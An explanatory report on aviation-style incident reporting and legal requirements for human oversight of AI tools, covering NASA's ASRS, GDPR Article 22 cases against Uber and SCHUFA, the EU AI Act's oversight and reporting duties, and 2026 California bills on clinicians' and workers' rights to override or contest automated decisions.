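Each symptom on the flight from Denpasar had several possible causes, but together they pointed to the left angle-of-attack sensor, which fed the stall warning and MCAS and also affected the captain's speed and altitude readings. A reviewer would have needed a report that listed every warning and how long it lasted, including any the reporter thought was a side effect, to see this. The captain had a reasonable theory about the stall warning, but by leaving the warning out of his report, he removed evidence that someone else needed to test that theory.

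The form should also have questions about what the machine did without a command, what the crew did to stop it and whether the problem came back. The captain in effect tested the last of these when he reconnected the motor, and the result was the most useful thing he could have reported. A question about recent repairs would have prompted him to report the new sensor.

Lion Air's manual already told crews to report stall warnings. A direct question on the form, such as whether the crew had disconnected any system, would probably have worked better than a rule that a tired pilot had to remember. A form for reporting the radiologist's missed bleed would need to ask for the scan, the tool's output, the software version and her own finding, so that a reviewer could reproduce the error.

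### How the US system handles a report

A log entry can get one aircraft repaired, but other airlines will not see it. The United States learned this in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

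The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports, because it recognised that its power to punish people would discourage them from reporting, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA runs the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976, and the FAA funds it.

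Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others can file a report online or by post. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and decide how to handle it. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can recognise a hazard the reporter has only partly described. They combine reports about the same event and select some for full analysis.

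An analyst may then phone the reporter to clarify details. Such a call might have revealed the stall warning and the cutout switches, which the Lion Air captain left out of his report. NASA can make these calls because ASRS is confidential but not anonymous, so staff know who filed a report while they are working on it. Afterwards, staff return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, remove all other identifying details and destroy the original. The edited account goes into a public database.

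If a report reveals a hazard, NASA can send an alert without names to an organisation with the power to fix it. In 2023, for example, NASA sent an alert that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA said it would have the charts corrected. NASA cannot order a correction, and ASRS is not built for emergencies. The Lion Air aircraft took off again less than eight hours after landing, before a five-day screening would have finished.

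### Limited protection from penalties

Someone who reports a mistake to ASRS also gets some protection from punishment. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a private pilot describes filing a report after briefly entering restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's message, and the pilot had misheard an instruction to stay out as permission to enter.

The FAA may still find that such a pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the case meets four conditions:

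- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

This immunity is therefore limited. It protects people from FAA penalties for honest mistakes, but the finding of a violation can remain on record. It is separate from employment laws against retaliation.

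The growth in reports is at least consistent with these protections working. ASRS received about 400 reports a month early on and now generally receives more than 10,000, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of those, and mechanics filed 260. NASA puts the total since 1976 at over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts. But some of the growth may have come from online filing and from reports that NASA receives through companies' own safety programmes, so the totals cannot show how much confidentiality or the penalty waiver contributed.

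Reading a large volume of reports also requires staff. Linda Connell, then the system's director, said in an older InvestigateWest article that funding had been flat since 1997 and that only 20% of reports were fully processed.

### Why the reports cannot give a rate

One credible report is enough to show that a hazard exists. How often the hazard occurs is harder to work out, because the number of reports depends on three other quantities:

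reports = flights × events per flight × share of events reported

The number of reports ASRS receives does not show what share of events people choose to report. Suppose pilots report half of 100 dangerous events one year and a fifth of 200 the next. Reports would fall from 50 to 40 even though the number of dangerous events had doubled.

ASRS reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic that year, so the drop is a poor guide to the risk per flight. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a US charter-aviation safety group, records a similarly ambiguous fall in a smaller programme, from 210 reports in January 2025 to 146 in June. The group considered seasonal effects and better safety as explanations, but it also cautioned that employees might simply have been reporting less, according to the aviation news outlet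 AIN (2025).

Measuring under-reporting requires an independent record of what happened. The Lion Air aircraft's flight recorder showed the original speed and altitude fault three times on 26 and 27 October, but crews logged it only twice. The maintenance contractor classed a fault as repetitive after three occurrences in 30 days, so the missing entry kept this one below the threshold. Researchers have also measured under-reporting in hospitals by comparing staff reports with other evidence.

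### Proposals to copy the system for AI

Several groups want a similar reporting system for AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a voluntary, confidential national hub in January 2025. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) names ASRS as a model. The hub would let contributors reveal their identity only to its staff. The paper recommends forms that require very little information but allow as much as possible. Such forms make reporting easier but can miss details, as the Lion Air log did, so the hub would need analysts who call contributors back. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has also proposed a voluntary hub inspired by ASRS.

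According to Mondaq, a 2026 draft on AI in the US Defense Department would combine incident reporting with software vulnerability handling and protection for people who disclose problems. Wei and Heim (2026) are more cautious. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, they compare reporting in nine safety-critical industries to work out when particular choices suit AI, such as having a regulator run the system. Like ASRS, they count events that could have caused harm as well as those that did.

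Some proposals for AI incident reporting adopt aviation's reports but not its protections for the people who file them. SAFE, a reporting framework for AI agents, has more than 120 backers and would require organisations to preserve nine categories of evidence after an incident, including prompts and human approvals. This would give reviewers much of the detail missing from the Lion Air log. But TinyFish points out in a commentary that SAFE has no neutral body to hold the data and no immunity for those who report, so someone suing the organisation could demand the same evidence. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's *AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that legal and competitive pressures will defeat any voluntary scheme, and proposes mandatory reporting with confidentiality protections.

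A more basic objection is that airlines have much more in common than users of AI do. They fly the same types of aircraft, their pilots learn similar procedures, and in the United States they all answer to the FAA. So a report from one crew is likely to matter to others, an analyst with cockpit experience can understand it, and it is obvious who should receive an alert. Two hospitals may use different AI tools, or different versions and settings of the same one, and a hospital and a trucking company may not share a regulator. The penalty waiver is also hard to copy. The FAA can offer it because it licenses pilots and can punish them, whereas someone who reports a faulty AI tool may be more worried about an employer or a lawsuit.

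This objection is strongest against a single hub for every kind of AI. NASA already runs a second confidential reporting system, for US railways, under an agreement with the railway regulator. According to NASA, the regulator also has agreements with the individual railway companies. A system for radiology tools alone could similarly rely on analysts who understand scans and send its alerts to the few companies that make the software.

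## European law: when human involvement counts and what overseers must be able to do

ASRS depends on people choosing to file reports and on others choosing to act on them, whereas the European Union has made parts of both human control and incident reporting compulsory. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people from decisions machines make about them. Courts have therefore had to settle when a human reviewer has really taken part. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead lists what a human overseer must be able to do, but its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

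### When a decision is solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

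An organisation can avoid Article 22 by having an employee take the decision, but not by appointing someone who approves whatever the software proposes. The national data protection regulators ruled this out in guidelines that they last revised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also expect that person to consider all the relevant data. Lecture slides by Zwenne (2022), a law professor in Leiden, quote a related passage, under which a decision is no longer solely automated if a person assesses the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision.

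Suppose software recommends dismissing a driver for fraud because he took long detours. An employee who can only click "confirm" lacks authority, and one who can reject the recommendation but doesn't know what the fraud score measures lacks competence. A manager with both still does not provide enough oversight if she looks only at the score and never checks whether roadworks had closed the direct route, because the regulators also want her to base her decision on more than the software's result.

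The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, sets a more demanding standard. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. To meet this standard, a company would have to measure whether a reviewer's involvement improved the decisions, as well as document her authority and the files she opened. The EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, so courts need not adopt its definitions.

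### The Uber dismissals

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that a group of London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. Only the first was about dismissal by algorithm, though people often describe all three that way. According to TaxiPoint, the first case involved four drivers whom Uber had dismissed, while six drivers in the second and three in the third, against Ola, wanted access to their personal data.

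Even the dismissed drivers were asking for information about how Uber's software had judged them. The GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the logic behind certain automated decisions, but the Dutch court held that this right covers only the solely automated decisions described in Article 22. The drivers' right to an explanation therefore depended on whether Uber's staff had played a meaningful part. Metikoš finds the court's reading too narrow and prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which has ordered an explanation even where a decision was not fully automated.

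Uber's process, as the company described it, meets the regulators' criteria fairly well. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, a program called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts besides the software's findings. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the team worked in Kraków and that Uber claimed it investigated every case by hand.

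In 2021, a lower court accepted Uber's version of events because the drivers had not contested it (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The appeal court overturned that finding and did not consider the reviews "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023). Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and it gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before permanently closing an account. There was no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers or given them a chance to respond.

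The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview gives the reviewer a source of information other than the software, though it does not prove that anyone listened. All four dismissals involved the same company and the same kind of allegation, so the different outcome suggests that the court gave considerable weight to evidence of what the reviewers had done.

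Uber was relying on the Kraków staff's work but failed to show what it had added, so the court did not need to find that the staff were careless. An employer in the same position would want a record of what the software recommended, what else the reviewer looked at, whether she spoke to the person concerned, and how often reviewers disagree with the software.

Uber was slow to comply. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records penalty payments of €584,000 in October 2023. In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or blocked them temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Uber plans to appeal and says it never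 automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters story on Euronext. In a separate collective claim, WIE International, a Dutch foundation, argues that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation also breach Article 22.

### When the score is the decision

The Amsterdam court looked at the people who acted after the software had produced its output. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered whether producing the output could itself count as a decision, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied an unfavourable score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions.

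The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with poor scores.

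So an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign at the end, if the outcome depends heavily on a score from someone else's software. How heavily the outcome must depend on the score is still open to argument. The ruling is also about contracts, and it does not settle whether a hospital's risk score could count as a decision in the same way.

Article 22 has a more basic limit in safety-critical work, because it protects only the person a decision is about, such as a driver, a borrower or perhaps a patient. It gives no rights to a pedestrian a car fails to recognise, and it does not require anyone to give an overseer adequate training or a workable override.

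### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official consolidated text, lists five abilities that overseers must have "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples below apply these abilities to the radiologist's haemorrhage tool.

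| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The radiologist knows that the tool is weak on thin bleeds |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She remembers that an unmarked scan may still show blood |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "no mark" means that the tool found nothing or could not read the scan |
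| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She reports a bleed that the tool missed |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control | Staff switch the tool off and every scan stays on the list in its ordinary order |

An override, the fourth ability, corrects one result but leaves the system running, so overseers also need the fifth, a stop control, for a system that may produce another bad result five seconds later, as MCAS did.

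The words "in a safe state" mean that a provider has to plan what happens after the stop as well as the stop itself. Radiologists can easily switch off a haemorrhage tool because they can read scans without it, but switching off a driving system on a motorway is dangerous unless the car can pull over or someone is ready to steer. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX stopped MCAS, but the Ethiopian Airlines crew then could not adjust the stabilizer by hand.

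The first three abilities correspond roughly to the preconditions for monitoring that Gaube and colleagues describe, and the last two to those for intervention. The list leaves out time, which Gaube and colleagues count as part of feasibility. The second ability is also limited, since a person can know about automation bias and still succumb to it. The EDPS cites an experiment in which radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

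For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can be especially serious.

### What the employer must do

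Providers can design AI systems for oversight, but deployers run them, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. A hospital, for example, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system works and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

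If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. This duty falls on the hospital, which, unlike the radiologist, has the power to withdraw the tool.

"Support" could be read to include enough time and staff, but Article 26 sets no figures for either, such as a limit on how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour or how many vehicles one remote agent assists. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An inspector would have to argue from the general wording that a particular workload made oversight ineffective.

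Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they "will be subject to" it. This wording fits a driver monitored by software better than a nurse who uses software to monitor patients. Article 26 requires employers only to inform workers and does not give them a veto, though national consultation rules may give their representatives more influence.

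### A nurse's flag on its way to the authority

Suppose an emergency department's AI tool ranks arriving patients by urgency and places a man with chest pain near the bottom of the list. A nurse sees that he is grey and sweating, moves him to the front and flags the case before she goes home.

Her flag must first reach somebody who monitors the tool for the hospital. The Act requires this monitoring but prescribes no reporting form and sets no deadline for reading the flag. The hospital then passes relevant information to the provider, which must also monitor its systems in use. One misplaced patient may not persuade the hospital that the tool is dangerous, but three in a week probably would. The hospital would then have to suspend the tool and inform the authority, even though nobody had been hurt. The Act can therefore cover near misses, as ASRS does, but only after a manager has decided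 that they amount to a risk.

If the nurse is busy and the man dies in the waiting room because the tool ranked him too low, the hospital has what the Act calls a *serious incident*. The term covers a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The hospital must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

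Article 73 requires the provider to report an incident to the authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system caused the death. The Act as adopted in 2024 also sets final deadlines for reporting.

| Type of serious incident | Latest time for the report |
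|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a slow internal process is risky for everyone. If the nurse's flag sits unread for a week, lawyers could argue about whether the hospital was already "aware".

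The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authority before making any change to the system that could obscure the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification. If the hospital cannot reach the provider, the hospital must make the report.

Many hospital tools are also medical devices. For these, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, while the 2017 Medical Device Regulation governs reports of harm to patients. The regulation sets similar deadlines of 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health. Hospitals therefore need to know which law covers a tool before an incident occurs.

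The AI Act does not require anyone along this route to tell the nurse what happened to her flag. Hospitals that want nurses to get a reply will have to arrange it themselves.

### Whether the nurse has a channel of her own

Articles 85 to 87 let people go outside the hospital, but each has a narrower purpose than reporting a wrong output.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The nurse can complain without her employer's permission and without proof that the tool has harmed her. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 sets no deadline for answering them.

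Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a deployer's decision can ask for a clear explanation of the high-risk system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. This right covers most of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. A worker dismissed on the basis of an AI score could use it, but a nurse who merely doubts a patient's ranking could not.

The Act's closest thing to a reporting channel for workers is Article 87, which applies the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive to infringements of the Act. Employers with at least 50 workers generally need a confidential internal channel, and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go directly to an external authority. The directive forbids retaliation against workers who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, even if they were mistaken.

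These protections are stronger than ASRS's limited immunity, but they depend on an infringement. A tool can misjudge a patient even when the provider and the hospital follow every rule. The nurse would have a good case for using the whistleblowing channel if her manager ignored a known danger and kept the tool running. For an ordinary fault, she depends on whatever reporting pathway the hospital has set up. Three months would also be far too long to wait for a reply about a tool that ranks emergency patients.

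### Which systems are high-risk, and when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it forms part of a regulated product. Several of the uses listed in Annex III are safety-critical. They include systems that act as safety components in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and systems that assess emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or sort emergency patients. Annex III also covers software that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers or to decide on dismissals. The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027.

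The product route covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, when listed EU laws require an outside body to assess that product. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease is usually covered as a medical device, so the radiologist's haemorrhage tool probably would be too. The duties for AI covered by this route apply from 2 August 2028.

The Act as adopted in 2024 leaves cars, aircraft, trains and ships largely to transport law, along with AI in aviation security equipment, including baggage screening. Article 14 does not apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes certain new transport rules. Neither the Uber vehicle in Tempe nor the Lion Air aircraft would have had to provide the five abilities under the Act itself, and MCAS might not have counted as AI because it followed fixed rules.

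The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Parliament and the Council adopted that May, postponed them. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the delay in preparing technical standards as one reason. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk, more than three months after its deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). More than 110 European businesses, among others, had lobbied for a two-year pause.

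Most of the rest of the Act took effect in August 2026. But until the high-risk duties apply, a nurse cannot rely on Article 26 to complain that her hospital has given its overseers too little training. Other law, including medical device rules and the GDPR, still applies.

### What providers and employers can test

Companies want to know what would count as "effectively" overseeing an AI system under Article 14. The EU normally answers such questions with harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement, so a missing standard leaves companies less certain of their position.

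The standard on oversight, EN 18229-1, is not ready. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, says the standard will cover how oversight fits into risk management, how to build it into a system, what deployers must do and what the instructions should contain, including the skills overseers need. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

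In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems. The system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer checks whether its staff notice them. In AESIA's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor passes by spotting the problem, marking the dose as wrong and entering the right one. The exercise tests both detection and correction, which a quiz about automation bias would not.

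AESIA would allow this only in test environments, since a false dose in live use could injure a patient. The restriction is sensible for insulin, but it weakens the evidence, because a doctor who knows she is being tested may look harder than she would at the end of a long shift. Planting errors in live work measures everyday attention better, but it is safe only if something reliably removes each error before anyone gets hurt.

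The guide also recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect, even when there are many actions to check. It advises against relying on people who can only reverse actions afterwards, which AESIA calls human-on-the-loop. (Other specialists use that term for a person who monitors the system live and can veto its actions.) Every system should have a way to shut it down immediately, and its records should show what the system proposed and what the person did. Such records would have helped Uber in the Amsterdam case if its reviewers had changed any of the system's decisions. But validating every action in a busy workplace can lead to rubber-stamping, which the Amsterdam court refused to count as human involvement.

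### Ben Green's objection

The policy scholar Ben Green (not Marc Green, who wrote about the Tempe crash) doubts that rules of this kind can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies require. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Green argued that such policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame a front-line employee when the algorithm fails.

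The EDPS gives several examples that fit this argument. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many issued them without a proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

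Another of its examples is an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases, which could mean that they trusted it blindly or that it was usually right. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to know how often officers agreed with the tool when it was wrong.

Green's criticism applies more directly to Article 22 than to the AI Act. Under Article 22, adding a genuine reviewer takes a decision outside the restriction, however poor the software is. The AI Act also sets requirements for accuracy, data and risk management, and Article 14 describes oversight as particularly relevant to risks that remain after those requirements are applied. Under the Act, therefore, a human check does not legally excuse a bad system. In practice, a provider may still decide that a weakness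 is tolerable because the instructions tell a doctor to watch for it. Uber's engineers made much the same assumption about the operator in Tempe.

One response is to make institutions prove that their oversight works. Johann Laux, a legal scholar whose work the EDPS discusses, calls for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight to allow for the possibility that overseers may be mistaken or biased. Organisations would have to justify using an automated system, rotate the people who supervise it and involve more than one person in decisions. They would also have to test their oversight and publish the results, and affected people could challenge them in court. Green similarly would require a government agency to justify the algorithm, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before going ahead.

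This reply accepts most of Green's evidence but draws a different conclusion from it. If people often miss errors, an employer should find out how often its own staff miss them under its own working conditions, and should also examine its incentives. The EDPS describes an EU study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more inclined to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests first. More training for individuals would do little to change this.

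Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a system effectively, and Article 26 requires that they are competent, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that they must catch. A hospital could keep a training certificate for every radiologist and still not know how many bleeds missed by the AI tool they would catch. If testing showed that they caught only half, the hospital could add a second reader or stop using the tool to rule out bleeds.

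## California in 2026: rights to override clinical AI and to human review of dismissals

The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to give authority to the people who oversee AI tools, but a nurse who can override a tool may still hesitate if she expects her manager to punish her for it. In 2026 California's legislature passed a bill to protect health workers in that position, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The same day he signed two related bills, one on clinicians' professional judgment and one on the use of software to discipline and dismiss workers.

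| Bill | Decision | Main rule | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Signed | Health care employers must take reasonable steps to let licensed staff use their own judgment when AI informs care | 1 January 2027 |
| AB 2575 | Vetoed | Employers could not have punished workers solely for overriding or relying on clinical AI | Never |
| SB 947 | Signed | Employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone by relying solely on an automated system | 1 July 2027 |

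Legislators amended all three bills several times, so some descriptions of them are out of date. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), for instance, prints the final text of the vetoed bill under a summary that still lists disclosure duties the legislature had removed.

### AB 1979: keeping the ability to disagree

AB 1979 covers hospitals and other health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), they must take "reasonable steps" whenever clinical decision support informs a patient's care, so that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". They also may not let AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or use AI to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Appointment reminders and similar messages are exempt.

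The March version of the bill was much stricter and would have barred these employers from using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 1979* (2026), a fact sheet from the union that sponsored the bill, argued that the ban would keep decisions about patients with licensed professionals. Read literally, the ban might also have covered the radiologist's haemorrhage tool, since reading a brain scan takes professional judgment.

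Legislators then tried a narrower rule that banned clinical decisions based solely on the software's output and required a professional to exercise independent judgment when approving one. In later amendments they removed the ban and replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise". A hospital can therefore probably comply as long as its doctors can disagree with the tool, even if they approve everything it recommends. The Amsterdam court refused to count that kind of approval as human involvement. A nurse with too many patients to check each alert could argue that she has lost that ability in practice, but the law does not specify whether "reasonable steps" include providing enough staff or time.

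Enforcement also weakened. Earlier versions would have made violations by hospitals and clinics a crime. Under the final law, the state's medical boards can act against a physician who breaks the rules, and a licensing board can seek a court order if the violation amounts to practising without a licence. The law does not ban retaliation or give nurses a complaint procedure.

These changes led the California Hospital Association to drop its opposition, and its *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists it as neutral on the amended bill. In May, Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, had urged legislators on the association's behalf to vote no unless they amended the bill. He argued that AI tools "are just that — tools", which save lives and reduce burnout when clinicians stay "at the forefront". Associations representing physicians, whose judgment the bill was meant to protect, had also opposed the bill in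 April, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### AB 2575: retaliation and blame

AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating or discriminating against a worker who provides direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," the output of clinical decision support. AB 1979 lacks this protection. Because AB 2575 covered both overriding the tool and relying on it, a nurse would not have had to work out which was safer for her job.

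A worker who suffered retaliation could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the official who enforces the state's employment laws. The commissioner would have had to investigate and could have ordered temporary relief while the case was open, issued a citation, or sued the employer.

Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, the level of skill the law expects of a competent professional, and follow their employer's written policies. A hospital could have used the second requirement to defeat the protection by writing a policy that told nurses to obey the software, so the bill excluded any policy that required workers to accept an output or refrain from overriding it.

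A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, discussed the bill in April. It noted that the ban on retaliation "may go too far" by shielding employees from professional accountability and placing all of it on the employer. Legislators then answered this early criticism by adding that the ban did not affect a worker's duty to meet the standard of care.

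The bill's other main provision concerned lawsuits by injured patients. A *superseding cause* is a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's mistake and the harm, ending the defendant's liability. AB 2575 would have stopped anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical tool from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was such an event. That argument shifts blame onto the worker in the moral crumple zone. California law already bars the related argument that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

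Under this ban, a company could still have presented evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how much of the fault lay with others, including the nurse. In August legislators added a provision allowing the company to show that it had taken reasonable precautions, such as giving clear warnings about the tool's limitations. The ban did not apply to malpractice claims against individual licensed caregivers.

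### A wrong sepsis alert

Suppose a ward uses an AI tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool raises an alert for a man whose heart is racing, and the hospital's protocol calls for a large volume of intravenous fluid. His nurse knows that he depends on dialysis to remove excess fluid and missed his last session, so more fluid could build up in his lungs. She holds off on the fluid, calls the doctor and records her reasons. The doctor finds no infection. A week later, her manager gives her a written warning for ignoring the alert.

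AB 1979 will help a nurse like her only indirectly. Once it takes effect, she can argue that a hospital that punishes correct overrides has not taken reasonable steps to protect her judgment, but the law gives her no way to get the warning withdrawn. For that, she would have to rely on her union contract or on other employment and whistleblower laws.

Under AB 2575, the nurse could have taken the disciplinary warning to the Labor Commissioner. The hospital would probably have replied that she broke a written policy. If the policy told nurses to start fluids after every alert, that defence would have failed, because the policy required them to defer to the software. If it told them to call a doctor before withholding treatment, and she had not called, the hospital could have disciplined her for that. The word "solely" would also have helped the hospital if it had a second genuine complaint,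 such as missing notes, because it could then have argued that the override was not the only reason for the warning.

Now suppose that she trusts the alert, gives the fluid and the man is badly injured. He sues the hospital and the tool's developer. Under current law, both can argue that her failure to override the alert was a superseding cause. They might well lose, since courts generally ask whether the later event was foreseeable, and a nurse can easily be expected to act on an alert designed for nurses. AB 2575 would have barred that argument, but the defendants could still have asked the jury to assign part of the fault to the nurse.

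A developer could reasonably object to being blamed if it had warned the hospital not to use the tool on dialysis patients and the hospital had never told its staff. The final bill would have let the developer present that warning as evidence. But the nurse can act on a warning only if she hears about it, and the legislature had already removed the part of the bill about informing staff.

The June version of the bill (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2026) would have required hospitals to tell staff, on request, which clinical AI tools were in use and, for each tool, its intended patients, its known risks and limitations, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. An earlier draft would have required hospitals to give staff this kind of information in writing without being asked, along with notice that they could override the tool. The bill passed without these duties, as the successive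 digests in CalMatters (2026) show. SB 503, another new California law, will require developers to give hospitals a statement of a tool's intended uses and foreseeable risks, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The law firm describes no duty to pass the statement on to nurses.

### Why the governor vetoed it

According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. He did not discuss the liability provision, so his view of it is unknown.

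Legislators had tried to address this objection. Under the final text, the commissioner would have had to decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. The commissioner's finding would not have settled a malpractice or licensing case.

That division of labour would work for the nurse in the example, because a doctor had already confirmed that she was right. It would be harder to apply if two experts disagreed about the fluids. The hospital would say it had punished her for poor care, and the commissioner could hardly judge whether this was an excuse without forming a view of the care. The governor's objection therefore has force in clinically disputed cases, but it is a weaker reason to deny protection in undisputed ones. A future bill could have the commissioner consult the nursing board in disputed cases.

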